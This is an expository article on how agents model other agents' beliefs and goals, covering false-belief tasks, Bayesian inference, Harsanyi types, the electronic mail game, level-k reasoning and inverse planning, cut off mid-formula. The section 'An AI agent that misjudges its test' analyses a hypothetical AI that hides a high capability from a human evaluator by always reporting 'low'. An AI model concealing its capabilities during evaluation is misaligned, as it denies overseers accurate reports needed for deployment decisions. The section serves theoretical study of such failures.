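# Errors in modelling another agent's model: unknown models, misread intentions and inherited mistakes

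## What it means to model another agent's model, and three ways to get it wrong

Agents often have to predict other agents. A driver guesses whether the oncoming car will turn, and trading software has to anticipate other trading software. To do this, an agent needs some representation of what the other agent believes, what it wants, and how it makes choices based on those beliefs and wants. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this representation a model of the other agent. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the capacity to attribute beliefs and goals to others and use them to predict behaviour. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has this capacity. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others makes it possible to predict behaviour.

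Some models of other agents do not ascribe beliefs to them. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model broadly, as a function that takes part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about the other agent. A tally of past choices would qualify. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, call such simple models subintentional. Their intentional models ascribe beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent, so only an intentional model can be wrong about what that agent believes or wants.

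### Two travellers and a bridge

Two agents, A and B, are each heading for a town across a river. B takes the bridge only if it thinks the chance of closure is below 50%, and otherwise makes a long detour. The true chance of closure today is 20%, which is also A's estimate. B has seen a bad forecast and believes the chance is 60%, so it takes the detour.

B's 60% is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. Whatever A thinks B's figure is, that is a second-order belief, a belief about another agent's belief about the world. The series continues. If B wanted to avoid A, B would have to guess A's route, and so guess what A thinks about the bridge; when A wonders whether B is doing this, A is forming a belief about B's belief about A's belief. People do not climb far with ease, and Premack and Woodruff thought about four embedded steps enough to make humans uncomfortable. (Some authors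 count from one lower. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, class the task of predicting a figure like B's 60% as first-order theory of mind.)

Even though A already has the right number for the bridge, A needs to model B's beliefs and wishes because the facts alone don't determine what B does. Suppose the true chance is 20% and B wants to reach town quickly. B crosses if B believes the chance is 20%, but detours if B believes it is 60%. If B has the correct 20% but wants to avoid A, B may detour anyway. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), treats other people's acts as facts about an uncertain world, on a par with natural disasters. In his view, other people's utilities matter to a decision-maker only as information that, combined with beliefs about their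 rationality, helps to predict what they will do.

A tally of B's past crossings can't replace a model of B. If B has crossed on nineteen of the last twenty days, the tally predicts a crossing today, even if B's forecast has changed. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi similarly criticise the standard way of planning under uncertainty, which treats other agents as noise in the environment. An agent that plans this way cannot learn about the others from repeated encounters. In their examples, explicit models of the other agent gave plans at least as good as the standard method's, and usually better. But beliefs about beliefs can nest without end, so in general only approximate solutions are computable.

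We can tell whether a predictor is modelling another agent's beliefs only when that agent is mistaken. Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas, and she picked the photograph of the solution on 21 of 24 trials. They took this as a sign that Sarah credited the man with a purpose and with knowledge of how to achieve it. According to Open University teaching material, several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, replied that Sarah might simply have solved the problem herself. As long as the actor knows what the observer knows, both explanations predict the same choices.

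False-belief tasks test whether a child predicts a person's action from that person's belief or from the real state of the world. *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* describes the best-known one, in which Sally leaves a marble in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the box has combined Sally's desire with the marble's real location, while a child who says the basket has used Sally's belief.

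B is in Sally's position, except that B's belief is a probability instead of a yes or no. Sicilia and Alikhani measure this error as "false uncertainty", the agent's probability minus the true one, which for B is 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40. A should use B's 0.60 to predict B's route, the true 0.20 to choose its own route, and the difference to judge whether B needs a warning.

### Three errors

Suppose first that A doesn't know what forecast B has seen, and assumes that B shares its 20%. Since 20% is below 50%, A predicts that B will cross, but B detours. A was right about B's destination, B's decision rule and the chance of closure, but wrong about B's estimate of that chance. In this error, called the *unknown model*, the modeller doesn't know some part of the other agent's beliefs, goals or way of deciding, and fills the gap with something else.

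A modeller that doesn't know part of another agent's model very often fills the gap with its own view, which is a form of projection. Premack and Woodruff described almost this procedure, which they called empathy, as a rival explanation of Sarah's success. On that account, the animal adopts the actor's purpose and picks what it would do itself, so it has a theory of mind for purposes but not for knowledge. They also proposed checking whether the predictions change with the actor. If they don't, the predictor is probably using itself as the stand-in. A fails this check because it would predict a crossing for any traveller with the same destination and the same rule. A could do better, even without discovering the 60%, by assigning probabilities to several forecasts that B might have, which is roughly what game theorists do with types and hierarchies of beliefs.

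Now let A see the detour and ask for the reason. Beforehand A gave a 10% chance to the idea that B is avoiding A. If B is avoiding A, a detour is certain. If B is not, A puts a detour at 5%, to cover an errand on the other road or a wrong turn. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that B is avoiding A:

0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.145 ≈ 0.69

After one detour, A's suspicion has risen from faint to 69%, even though B has nothing against A. This is a *misread intention*, in which the modeller attributes to the other agent a goal it is not pursuing.

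The 5% did the damage. It is so low because A still takes for granted that B shares its view of the bridge, in which case an innocent B would have next to no reason to go round. Let A allow instead a 30% chance that B's forecast is pessimistic enough to make it detour, and keep the old 5% for the remaining 70%. The chance of an innocent detour becomes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335, and the posterior becomes

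0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.335) ≈ 0.25

A's suspicion still rises from 10% to 25%, as it should, because a detour is some evidence of avoidance. But how hostile B looks depends heavily on how well informed A thinks B is. Here A misread B's intention because it didn't know B's model. A could also know about the 60% and still misread the intention by starting with far too high a prior on avoidance.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, produced the same effect in a maze. An agent wanted one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key worked once. In one run, the agent used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and then could not open the second. On average, the 18 human observers recognised red as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. A comparison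 program assumed that agents plan optimally apart from slips in single actions. Because it did not allow for a bad plan to reach red, its estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. Even an observer who allows for bad plans may find that behaviour is consistent with several goals.

A could also draw a quite different conclusion from the detour, namely that B knows something. Say A treats it as a signal that is right 80% of the time, so that B would detour on 80% of the days when the bridge is closed and on 20% of the days when it is open. Then A's own estimate of closure becomes

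0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50

A's estimate has risen from 20%, which was correct, to 50%. The bad forecast would have made B detour whether the bridge was open or closed, so the detour carried no information and A should have stayed at 20%. This is the *inherited mistake*, in which an error in another agent's forecast becomes part of the modeller's own belief about the world. The error can also change what A does. If A follows the same rule as B, 50% is no longer below the threshold, so A detours too. The next traveller then has two detours to learn from, which may start an information cascade.

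A went wrong by assuming that B's belief rested on evidence B did not have. A's arithmetic was sound, and so was the general policy of learning from others. If B's evidence had been as good as A assumed, 50% would have been the right answer and ignoring B would have been a mistake.

### Containing a mistake without correcting it or adopting it

To predict B, A has to include B's 60% estimate of the chance of closure in its model of B, even if A knows the estimate is wrong. Using A's own 20% instead would make the model more accurate about the river but less accurate about B. A therefore has to keep both figures and remember which is B's. If A replaces B's figure with its own, it will predict B's behaviour wrongly or, after the detour, suspect B unfairly. A can also adopt B's mistake by replacing its own figure with B's.

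Chess shows how much predicting what an agent will do can differ from knowing what it should do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how often chess engines pick the move a human player made. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, matched between 33% and 41% of moves. Limiting how many moves it looked ahead weakened it but did not make its choices more human. The strongest versions were the best at predicting players of almost every strength, including weak ones. Maia, a network that learned from human games instead of from games against itself, matched 46% to 53% of moves and was also the best at predicting blunders. Search is a large part of what makes engines strong, but when Maia searched ahead before answering, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. This is probably because search pulls the prediction towards the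 move the player should have made, which is a form of silent correction.

The newest version, Maia-3, reaches 57.1% on a test set where the original Maia gets 51.6%. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built it on a network design that they also trained for playing strength, using games an engine played against itself. Used this way, the design added over 100 rating points to the engine Leela, which went on to beat Stockfish in major tournaments. The same design can therefore predict human blunders and avoid them, as long as its builders keep the two training targets separate.

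People find the separation harder. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, review research on how hard it is to ignore what one knows when judging a less informed point of view. Adults pass the Sally task easily, but *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) reports that their own knowledge of an outcome still biases their reasoning about someone else's belief when the measures are sensitive enough. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), language models showed a cruder form of this problem, often treating a user's sincere false belief as an error to fix.

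Some evidence of adoption comes from infants. In *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023) showed infants an animation in which a ball went behind one screen while an onlooker watched, then behind another after curtains had closed in front of the onlooker. The time infants spent looking when a screen came down suggested that 8-month-olds expected the ball where the onlooker had last seen it, even though they had seen it move. Infants of 12 months showed no such expectation. It is unsettled whether adults show a similar effect. Several experiments found interference from another person's view, but *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* found none. A's inherited mistake does not depend on the answer, because A reached it by explicit inference.

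*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides some evidence of how a language model keeps the two entries apart. It examines the internal components of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model that succeeds at false-belief stories. One group of components tracks whether a representation diverges from the current state of the world, and a separate, later group retrieves the answer. These components seem to be largely general-purpose, though some parts may be specific to beliefs. They solve only half of A's problem, because nobody has told A about B's forecast, whereas the reader of a false-belief story is told what Sally saw.

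### How deep to go, and how anyone could tell

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player acts naively, a level-1 player chooses the action that does best against level-0 play (the best response), a level-2 player makes the best response to level-1 play, and so on. People in experiments typically reason at levels 1 to 2, even when they have plenty of time and something to write on, according to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026). The scheme has an unknown model built into it, because each player assumes the others reason one level below it. Two level-2 players, for example, each mistake the other for a level-1 player.

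In the bridge example, we stipulate B's 60%, as theory can always do, and derive what follows. Anyone studying real agents has to obtain the number, and choices alone may not reveal it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives a case in which level-0 and level-2 players make the same proposal, so no observer could tell them apart. Experimenters who work with people can also ask them for their beliefs. Gill and Rosokha (2026) did so for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, and used both choices and beliefs to class a substantial fraction of their subjects as level-1 or level-2. With AI agents, an experimenter can also write B's information directly into its instructions and run the same encounter many times. Records of deployed systems offer real stakes but seldom include a measurement of what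 any party believed, so anyone using them to diagnose a misread intention usually has to reconstruct those beliefs.

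## Game theory for players who do not know each other's models

A can assign probabilities to the forecasts that B might have seen, and this works as long as B isn't trying to predict A. If B is also trying to predict A, each needs probabilities for what the other believes, then for what the other believes about those beliefs, and so on without end.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought an infinite regress of expectations was the basic reason why game theory had made so little progress with players who lack full information about the game. One of his examples is a pair of firms that compete on price, each unsure of the other's costs and finances. Firm 1's choice depends on what it expects firm 2's payoffs to be, on what it thinks firm 2 expects firm 1's payoffs to be, and so on. Firm 1 therefore needs a probability distribution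 over payoff functions, then a distribution over such distributions, then a distribution over those. Robert Aumann had shown how to define these distributions properly, but Harsanyi still found them far too cumbersome to work with.

### Types and the common prior

Harsanyi avoided writing out the regress of beliefs about beliefs by putting everything private to a player into one variable, the player's type. A firm's type covers its costs, its finances and what it knows about the other firm. Each firm knows its own type and assigns probabilities to the other's, and the types already contain the regress.

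Two types for each traveller are enough to generate beliefs of every order. Suppose B either has or hasn't seen the pessimistic forecast. A is either alert, and gives a 30% chance that B saw it, or relaxed, and gives 10%. If B saw the forecast, B thinks the two types of A are equally likely. B then has a second-order belief, that A's probability is equally likely to be 30% or 10%. An alert A gives a 30% chance that B holds this second-order belief, which is a third-order belief.

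It was not obvious that such a scheme could represent every possible set of beliefs. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that it can represent every coherent one, meaning every infinite hierarchy of beliefs in which the different orders agree with one another. They constructed the universal type space, which contains all of these hierarchies. Each hierarchy is a type, with definite beliefs about the other players' types.

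For most of his analysis, Harsanyi also assumed that chance draws all the players' types at the start from a single joint distribution, called the common prior. Every player knows this distribution but sees only its own type. This assumption turns the original game into something like a card game, where players know the deck but can't see each other's hands. The Nash equilibria of the new game, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', then serve as equilibria of the original.

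The assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose A has no information that B lacks, and gives a 30% chance that B puts closure of the bridge at 60% and a 70% chance that B puts it at 20%. If the two started from the same prior and B has merely learned more, A must expect B's figure to be right on average. A's own figure then has to be

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.32

and A cannot keep its 20%. It could keep it if it had evidence of its own that B had not seen. But A may simply think that B trusts a worthless forecast, and a common prior does not allow this. Players with a common prior can be ignorant of each other's types, but they can't be mistaken about how the types came about.

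### The electronic mail game

Players who share a prior and know a great deal about what the other knows can still fail to coordinate. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the standard example. The version here has two generals and uses the payoffs from *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014).

The enemy is weak or strong with equal probability. If it is weak and both generals attack, each gains 1. A general who attacks alone loses 2, and so does any general who attacks a strong enemy. A general who doesn't attack gets 0. Only general 1 learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, general 1's computer sends a message to general 2's computer, which automatically sends back a confirmation. General 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance, say 10%, of failing to arrive, and the exchange stops the first time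 one does. The generals then decide whether to attack, each knowing only how many messages their own computer has sent.

When the enemy is weak, a general who thinks the other general will attack with probability *p* expects a payoff of *p* − 2(1 − *p*) from attacking. This is positive only if *p* is above two thirds, and the rest of the argument follows by induction.

1. If the enemy is strong, general 1 knows it and stays put.
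2. Suppose general 2 has received nothing. Either the enemy is strong (probability 0.50) or it is weak and the first message went missing (0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05). The enemy is therefore strong with probability 0.50/0.55, about 91%, and general 2 stays put whatever general 1 might do in the other case.
3. Suppose general 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either the message went missing (0.10) or it arrived and the reply went missing (0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09). The first has probability 0.10/0.19, about 53%, and in that case general 2 stays put, by step 2. The chance of an attack by general 2 is at most 47%, which is too low, so general 1 stays put.
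4. Suppose general 2 has received one message, replied and heard nothing more. The odds are the same, 53% to 47%, and general 2 stays put, by step 3.

The argument repeats for every number of messages, so the generals never attack, even after ten thousand confirmations. More reliable equipment does not help. With a loss rate of 1%, the first twenty messages all arrive 82% of the time, but a general waiting for the next one still thinks there is a 50.3% chance that the other has seen one message fewer. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

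The induction works whenever the loss from attacking alone is at least as large as the gain from attacking together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, for example, uses the same induction with a gain of 2, a loss of 4 and slightly uneven priors.

After a long exchange, both generals know that the enemy is weak, both know that the other knows, and so on through many levels. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real players would still hold back then. He suspected that they would depart from the theory because, unlike game theorists, they do not reason by mathematical induction.

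### Beliefs too high to observe

Near-common knowledge can also favour attacking. Weinstein and Yildiz showed this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), with a mirror image of the game in which everyone attacks. In their setup, each player gets θ from a joint attack and θ − 1 from a lone one, and half of all messages are lost. The players exchange messages when θ is 0.4. If the only other possibility is θ = −0.4, where attacking is never worthwhile, the hesitation spreads up the chain as before and nobody attacks.

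Now let the other possibility be θ = 1.2, where attacking is better whatever the other player does. The player that receives no message attacks, because θ is probably 1.2. A player waiting for its first reply knows that θ is not 1.2, but thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its message was lost, and so at least a two-thirds chance that the other player will attack. It would lose 0.6 by attacking alone and gain 0.4 by attacking together, so its expected gain from attacking is at least 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.07. That player therefore attacks too, and so does every player further up the chain.

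So two players can know that θ is 0.4, and know that the other knows it, through a thousand levels, and still have only one reasonable action. That action is to attack in one version and to hold back in the other. The versions differ only in the state that the players have ruled out, which still matters at very high levels of the hierarchy of beliefs, where one player might suspect that the other suspects it is possible.

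Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this happens generally. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, where the others' actions are also best responses to some beliefs, and so on. For any type from a finite model and any action that is rationalizable for it, there is another type whose beliefs agree almost exactly with the first type's, up to any chosen order, and for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The proof starts with types for which some action is best whatever the others do. It then constructs types that expect to face those types, then types that expect to face the new ones, and so on. Each round determines the new types' behaviour while changing beliefs only at a higher order.

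Economists usually deal with multiple equilibria by adding a rule that picks one, such as the one with the highest payoffs for all. The theorem undermines such rules for an observer who can measure beliefs only up to some finite order. The only predictions that hold despite small measurement errors are those that are true of every rationalizable action, and these don't need a rule. An agent that doesn't know another's model may therefore never get enough answers to predict the other's choice by asking what it believes and what it believes others believe.

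How far this applies to real cases depends partly on which mistakes about payoffs one is willing to consider. The theorem requires that every action be the best one under some payoffs that common knowledge does not rule out. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that this requirement is needlessly demanding in many settings. The mirror-image game also assigns a prior probability of one half to θ = 1.2. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that the example would fail if θ had to be 0.4 with high probability from the start. They reply that many real situations have no such starting point. The players simply have their beliefs, and the lottery that draws types is a device of the theorist.

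### Players who stop after a few steps

Rubinstein himself made the more obvious complaint, that people do not reason through a thousand levels. In experiments, they usually reason through one or two. Strzalecki worked out what happens in the mail game when each general can take only a limited number of steps of reasoning and believes that the other can take fewer.

Suppose that a level-0 general attacks regardless of the messages, and that each higher level expects to face exactly the level below, as in the usual level-k scheme. A level-1 general attacks after at least one message, since the enemy is weak and it expects the other general to attack. General 1 at level *k* attacks after sending more than *k*/2 messages, so at level 10 it must send at least six. The required number keeps growing with the level, so no number of messages is enough for every level.

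The result changes if the generals spread their beliefs over several lower levels. Suppose general 1 is at level 2 and has sent one message without getting a reply. General 2 holds back only if it is at level 1 and received nothing. If general 1 gives probability *q* to general 2 being at level 1, and 10% of messages are lost, the chance of both is *q* × 0.53. General 1 attacks if this is below one third, which means *q* must be below about 63%. Strzalecki showed that some finite number of messages is enough for everyone to attack, however high their level, provided that players' beliefs do not keep concentrating on the levels just below their own as levels rise. This still holds if some generals reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know it.

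This depends a good deal on the level-0 general. If that general never attacks, generals at higher levels need not attack either. Still, the theory fits an experiment by Colin Camerer, described by Strzalecki, in which people played a version of the game with a cap on the number of messages. In the early rounds, everyone who had seen six or more messages attacked. After several repetitions, players required more messages before they would attack, and eventually the number they required exceeded the cap. Either they had come to expect cleverer opponents or they had become better at the game themselves. In both cases, practice brought their play closer to the prediction for players with unlimited reasoning.

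Limited reasoning can matter even when no player's own reasoning is limited. In *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, Heifetz and Kets (2018) point out that the ordinary universal type space implicitly assumes that every player reasons through all orders of belief, believes that the others do, and so on without end. Heifetz and Kets allow this chain to stop at some very high order, where a player considers an opponent who thinks only about the payoffs and has no view about what others will do.

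In their example, two players decide whether to invest. Investing is best for a player who gives the good state a probability above 2/3, and staying out is best below 1/3. In between, each player wants to do what the other does. The shallow opponent, if its probability is in this middle range, might reasonably do either, and so might any opponent with nearly the same beliefs. A player that expects to face this opponent can't rule out either action, so it might do either too. This indecision passes up the hierarchy, as the hesitation did in the mail game. Small errors in measuring beliefs then no longer single out one action. In a class of such models, every equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers its own action survives small errors.

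A later paper, *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté*, extends the result to cases where limited reasoning is only an extremely remote rumour. The extreme sensitivity that Weinstein and Yildiz found thus depends on common belief in unlimited reasoning, which hardly anyone would defend as a description of real players. This helps the observer little, though, because several equilibria may now survive and the players' beliefs alone do not determine which one they will choose.

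### An AI agent that misjudges its test

In the games worked through so far, a player could be wrong about how far the other reasons, but nobody was sure of something false about the rules or the payoffs. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops the common prior to allow for players who are certain that they are in a different game. It starts from the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows that show what each agent sees before it decides. An ordinary MAID describes one game that everybody knows. The incomplete-information version is a collection of MAIDs, each with a record of what every agent believes about which of them is real.

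The running example is an evaluation. An AI agent has a high capability with probability 10% and a low one with probability 90%. The agent knows which it has and reports either "low" or "high". A human then decides whether to deploy it. The human is testing for honesty, but the agent is certain that the test is for dangerous capabilities and that both sides know this.

| | The real game | The game the AI agent believes in |
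|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The capability and the report | The report only |
| Human's payoff for deploying | +1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | +1 if the capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| AI agent's payoff | +1 if the human deploys it, −1 if not | The same |

In the real game it is an equilibrium for the AI agent to tell the truth and for the human to deploy it whenever it does. Both then get 1, the most that either can get. In the imagined game it is an equilibrium for the AI agent always to report "low" and for the human to deploy on that report. The imagined human knows that the report carries no information, but deploying is still worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, which is better than nothing. (It would stop being worthwhile if high capability were more common than one in six.)

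The AI agent plays its part in the imagined game's equilibrium, and the human plays theirs in the real game's. When the capability is low, the AI agent reports it truthfully and the human deploys the agent. When it is high, the AI agent hides it, and the human sees that the report is false and does not deploy the agent. The AI agent's average payoff falls from 1 to 0.8, and the human's from 1 to 0.9. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game. In the real game, the AI agent would do better by telling the truth, and in the imagined game, the human cannot see the capability and so cannot punish a false report.

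The AI agent and the human had no conflict of interest, since honesty would have given both of them everything they wanted. The loss came entirely from the AI agent's wrong model of the human. The agent thought the human wanted weakness, when the human wanted honesty, and it was also wrong about what the human could see.

No common prior can produce these beliefs. The AI agent gives the real game a probability of zero whether the real game or the imagined game is the true one. Any prior that produced its beliefs would also have to give the real game zero, yet the human is certain of the real game. Such cases are not unusual, since Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook result that belief systems compatible with a common prior have measure zero among all belief systems, roughly as a line has no area within a plane.

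### Solving from the bottom up

Nash equilibria still exist in such games under mild conditions, but Foxabbott and colleagues think they are the wrong tool. An equilibrium has to specify what the human would do in the imagined game. The real human is certain they are not in that game, so any behaviour there counts as a best response, even tossing a coin. The AI agent, however, thinks the imagined game is real and expects the human in it to act sensibly, and the equilibrium gives it no reason to expect a coin toss.

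One proposal is to cut the hierarchy of beliefs off at a finite depth and work upwards. At the lowest level, an agent treats the other's behaviour as fixed and solves an ordinary decision problem. The agent one level up then treats that solution as the other's fixed behaviour and chooses its own best response, and so on. The evaluation uses three levels.

1. The AI agent thinks that the human expects truthful reports. A human with the imagined payoffs would then deploy on "low" and refuse on "high".
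2. The AI agent's best response to that human is always to report "low".
3. The real human foresees this, sees the capability, and deploys only when the report is true.

The result is the outcome described above, now with a reason behind each choice. The method also needs the agents to be open-minded, meaning that for any observation an agent might make, it gives some probability to a game in which that observation is possible. Otherwise an agent could reach a position for which it has no plan.

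The answer also depends on the assumption made at the lowest level, as it does in level-k reasoning. Suppose the AI agent thought that the human expects random reports. The imagined human would then learn nothing from a report and deploy either way, for the same average of 0.4. The AI agent would have no reason to hide anything or to be honest. Whether it hides its ability therefore depends on its guess about what the human expects, even though the payoffs of the game are unchanged.

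Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDPs use the same kind of recursion. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes a single agent that acts over time in a world it sees imperfectly. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about the other agents' models, including their beliefs and, to some finite depth, their beliefs about the agent's own beliefs. At the lowest level, an agent treats the others as part of the environment. The framework does not need a common prior because it is used only to work out what one agent should do given its own beliefs.

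Foxabbott and colleagues see the main difference between their diagrams and interactive POMDPs in what agents can disagree about. In their diagrams, agents can disagree about the structure of the game itself, such as whether the human sees the capability, as well as about one another's types. Interactive POMDPs are better suited to long encounters, in which an agent keeps revising its probabilities for the other's models as it watches the other act. In both, the user must choose how many levels of nested models to include and how an agent at the lowest level behaves.

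### Can a player learn the other's model?

Watching the other act is the obvious remedy for not knowing its model. It would not help the AI agent in the evaluation, which gave the real game zero probability. Bayes' rule never raises a zero, so a thousand more evaluations would leave it just as sure. (Learning with a misspecified model has its own theory, which belongs with inherited errors.)

To learn how another player behaves, a player must at least start by giving the truth some positive probability. This condition is called a "grain of truth", and the probability can be tiny. Suppose A lists fixed rules that B might follow and weights each by its initial probability. Each day, A predicts the action with the most total weight among the rules that still fit B's behaviour. Every wrong prediction then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If B's actual rule began with a weight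 of one in a thousand, A can be wrong at most nine times, however long they play, because a tenth mistake would leave less weight than the true rule alone has. There is no such limit if B's rule is missing from the list.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which players know their own payoffs but not the others', and each makes the best response to its beliefs about how the others play. They proved that if those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players come to predict the course of the game accurately and their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need a common prior, but they learn only about what actually happens. For example, an AI agent that has never reported a high capability gets no evidence about how the human would respond to such a report,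 and may hold a false belief about it forever.

An opponent who is also learning is hard to include in a player's list of possible opponents. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player has a list of deterministic strategies and can learn to predict any opponent who uses one of them. If each player's own strategy were on the other's list, both would eventually predict correctly and win every round. That is impossible, since one player's win is the other's loss, so at least one player must be using a strategy that is not on the other's list.

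John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the conflict extends to a large class of repeated games and to strategies that involve chance. In these games, three desirable conditions can't all hold: the players can learn any strategy in some set, the set is varied and similar for both players, and each player's best response lies within it. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, but its assumption is demanding. The assumption can always be satisfied if both players expect an equilibrium from the outset, but then they have little left to learn.

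The same obstacle arises in computer science. An ideal learner might list every computable opponent, but the calculation this requires is not computable, so two such learners do not appear on each other's lists. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein got around this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the device. When any definite answer would make itself wrong, as in matching pennies, the device may answer at random.

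The set of all programs that may consult the oracle includes the agents that respond optimally to beliefs over that set, so each learner's set of possible opponents includes the other learner. Leike and his co-authors also described agents that learn to play approximate equilibria in games they did not know beforehand. But all the agents must share the same oracle, which no computer can run exactly, though a program can approach it in the limit.

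Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on this construction. Earlier theories treat an agent's own policy as separate from the world, but in their theory each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent inside it, so the agent has to predict its own actions along with everything else. If its hypotheses contain a grain of truth, its predictions converge on the truth even while the other agents are still learning. Using reflective oracles, they can construct a set of hypotheses that contains a grain of truth and includes every computable universe.

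An agent that is uncertain about itself can treat its own choices as evidence about others. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one AI agent, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the usual analysis recommends that both defect. A self-predicting agent reasons that its copy will choose as it does, so it cooperates, and both do better than if they had both defected. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents eventually each respond almost optimally to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar the others are to them.

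The agents even start out inclined to believe that others resemble them. Their prior favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe has a shorter description if its inhabitants are alike. This is close to projection, which misled A about the bridge, but the agent also assigns some probability to universes full of agents unlike it. If the others turn out to be different, the evidence can change its mind, though it will already have lost out if it cooperated with one of them in the meantime.

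## Why behaviour does not settle what an agent intends

A player can learn to predict another's moves without learning what the other wants, and that may be all the player needs as long as the situation stays the same. But agents with different goals can behave alike in one situation and differently in the next. Anyone who wants to help an agent, or to decide whether to blame it, also needs to know its goal.

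### Running a planner backwards

The standard method, Bayesian inverse planning, asks how likely the observed actions would be under each goal the agent might have. For a goal *g* and actions *a*,

P(*g* | *a*) = P(*a* | *g*) × P(*g*) / Σ P(*a* | *g′*) × P(*g′*)

where the sum runs over all the goals the observer considers. P(*g*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. To get P(*a* | *g*), the observer has to assume some way of turning a goal into actions, which researchers call a planner. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational planner, which picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value). It makes mistakes, but costly ones less often, and the larger β is, the closer it comes to always choosing the best action.

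Suppose a pedestrian turns left at a junction. Turning left saves two minutes for someone going to the library and costs one minute for someone going to the park, and the observer thinks both goals equally likely. With β = 1 per minute, the planner turns left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88 if it wants the library and 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 if it wants the park. The probability of the library is then

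0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77

If the observer assumes instead that the pedestrian is holding the map upside down and mistakes left for right, the two likelihoods become 0.12 and 0.73, and the probability that the pedestrian is going to the library falls to 0.14. The probability changes only because the observer assumes a different planner, since the pedestrian makes the same turn in both cases.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this method from a short list of goals to reward functions, which give a score to every action in every state. The observer looks for a reward function under which the assumed planner would behave as the agent did. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists had independently developed much the same mathematics for inferring what consumers want. The largest published application they know of used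 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' route preferences, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. A reward function that leads to good routes is adequate for recommending them even if it misstates why people like them, but it is not enough for an observer who wants to know people's reasons.

Even an observer who knows the planner exactly can't pin down a single reward function. Take one that pays the pedestrian 90 for entering a bakery and charges 100 for leaving it one step later. If the pedestrian discounts rewards by a factor γ = 0.9 per step, the charge is worth 90 at the moment of entry. The two payments cancel, and the pedestrian behaves as if neither existed. In general, for any function Φ of the state, the reward function

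R₂(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R₁(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

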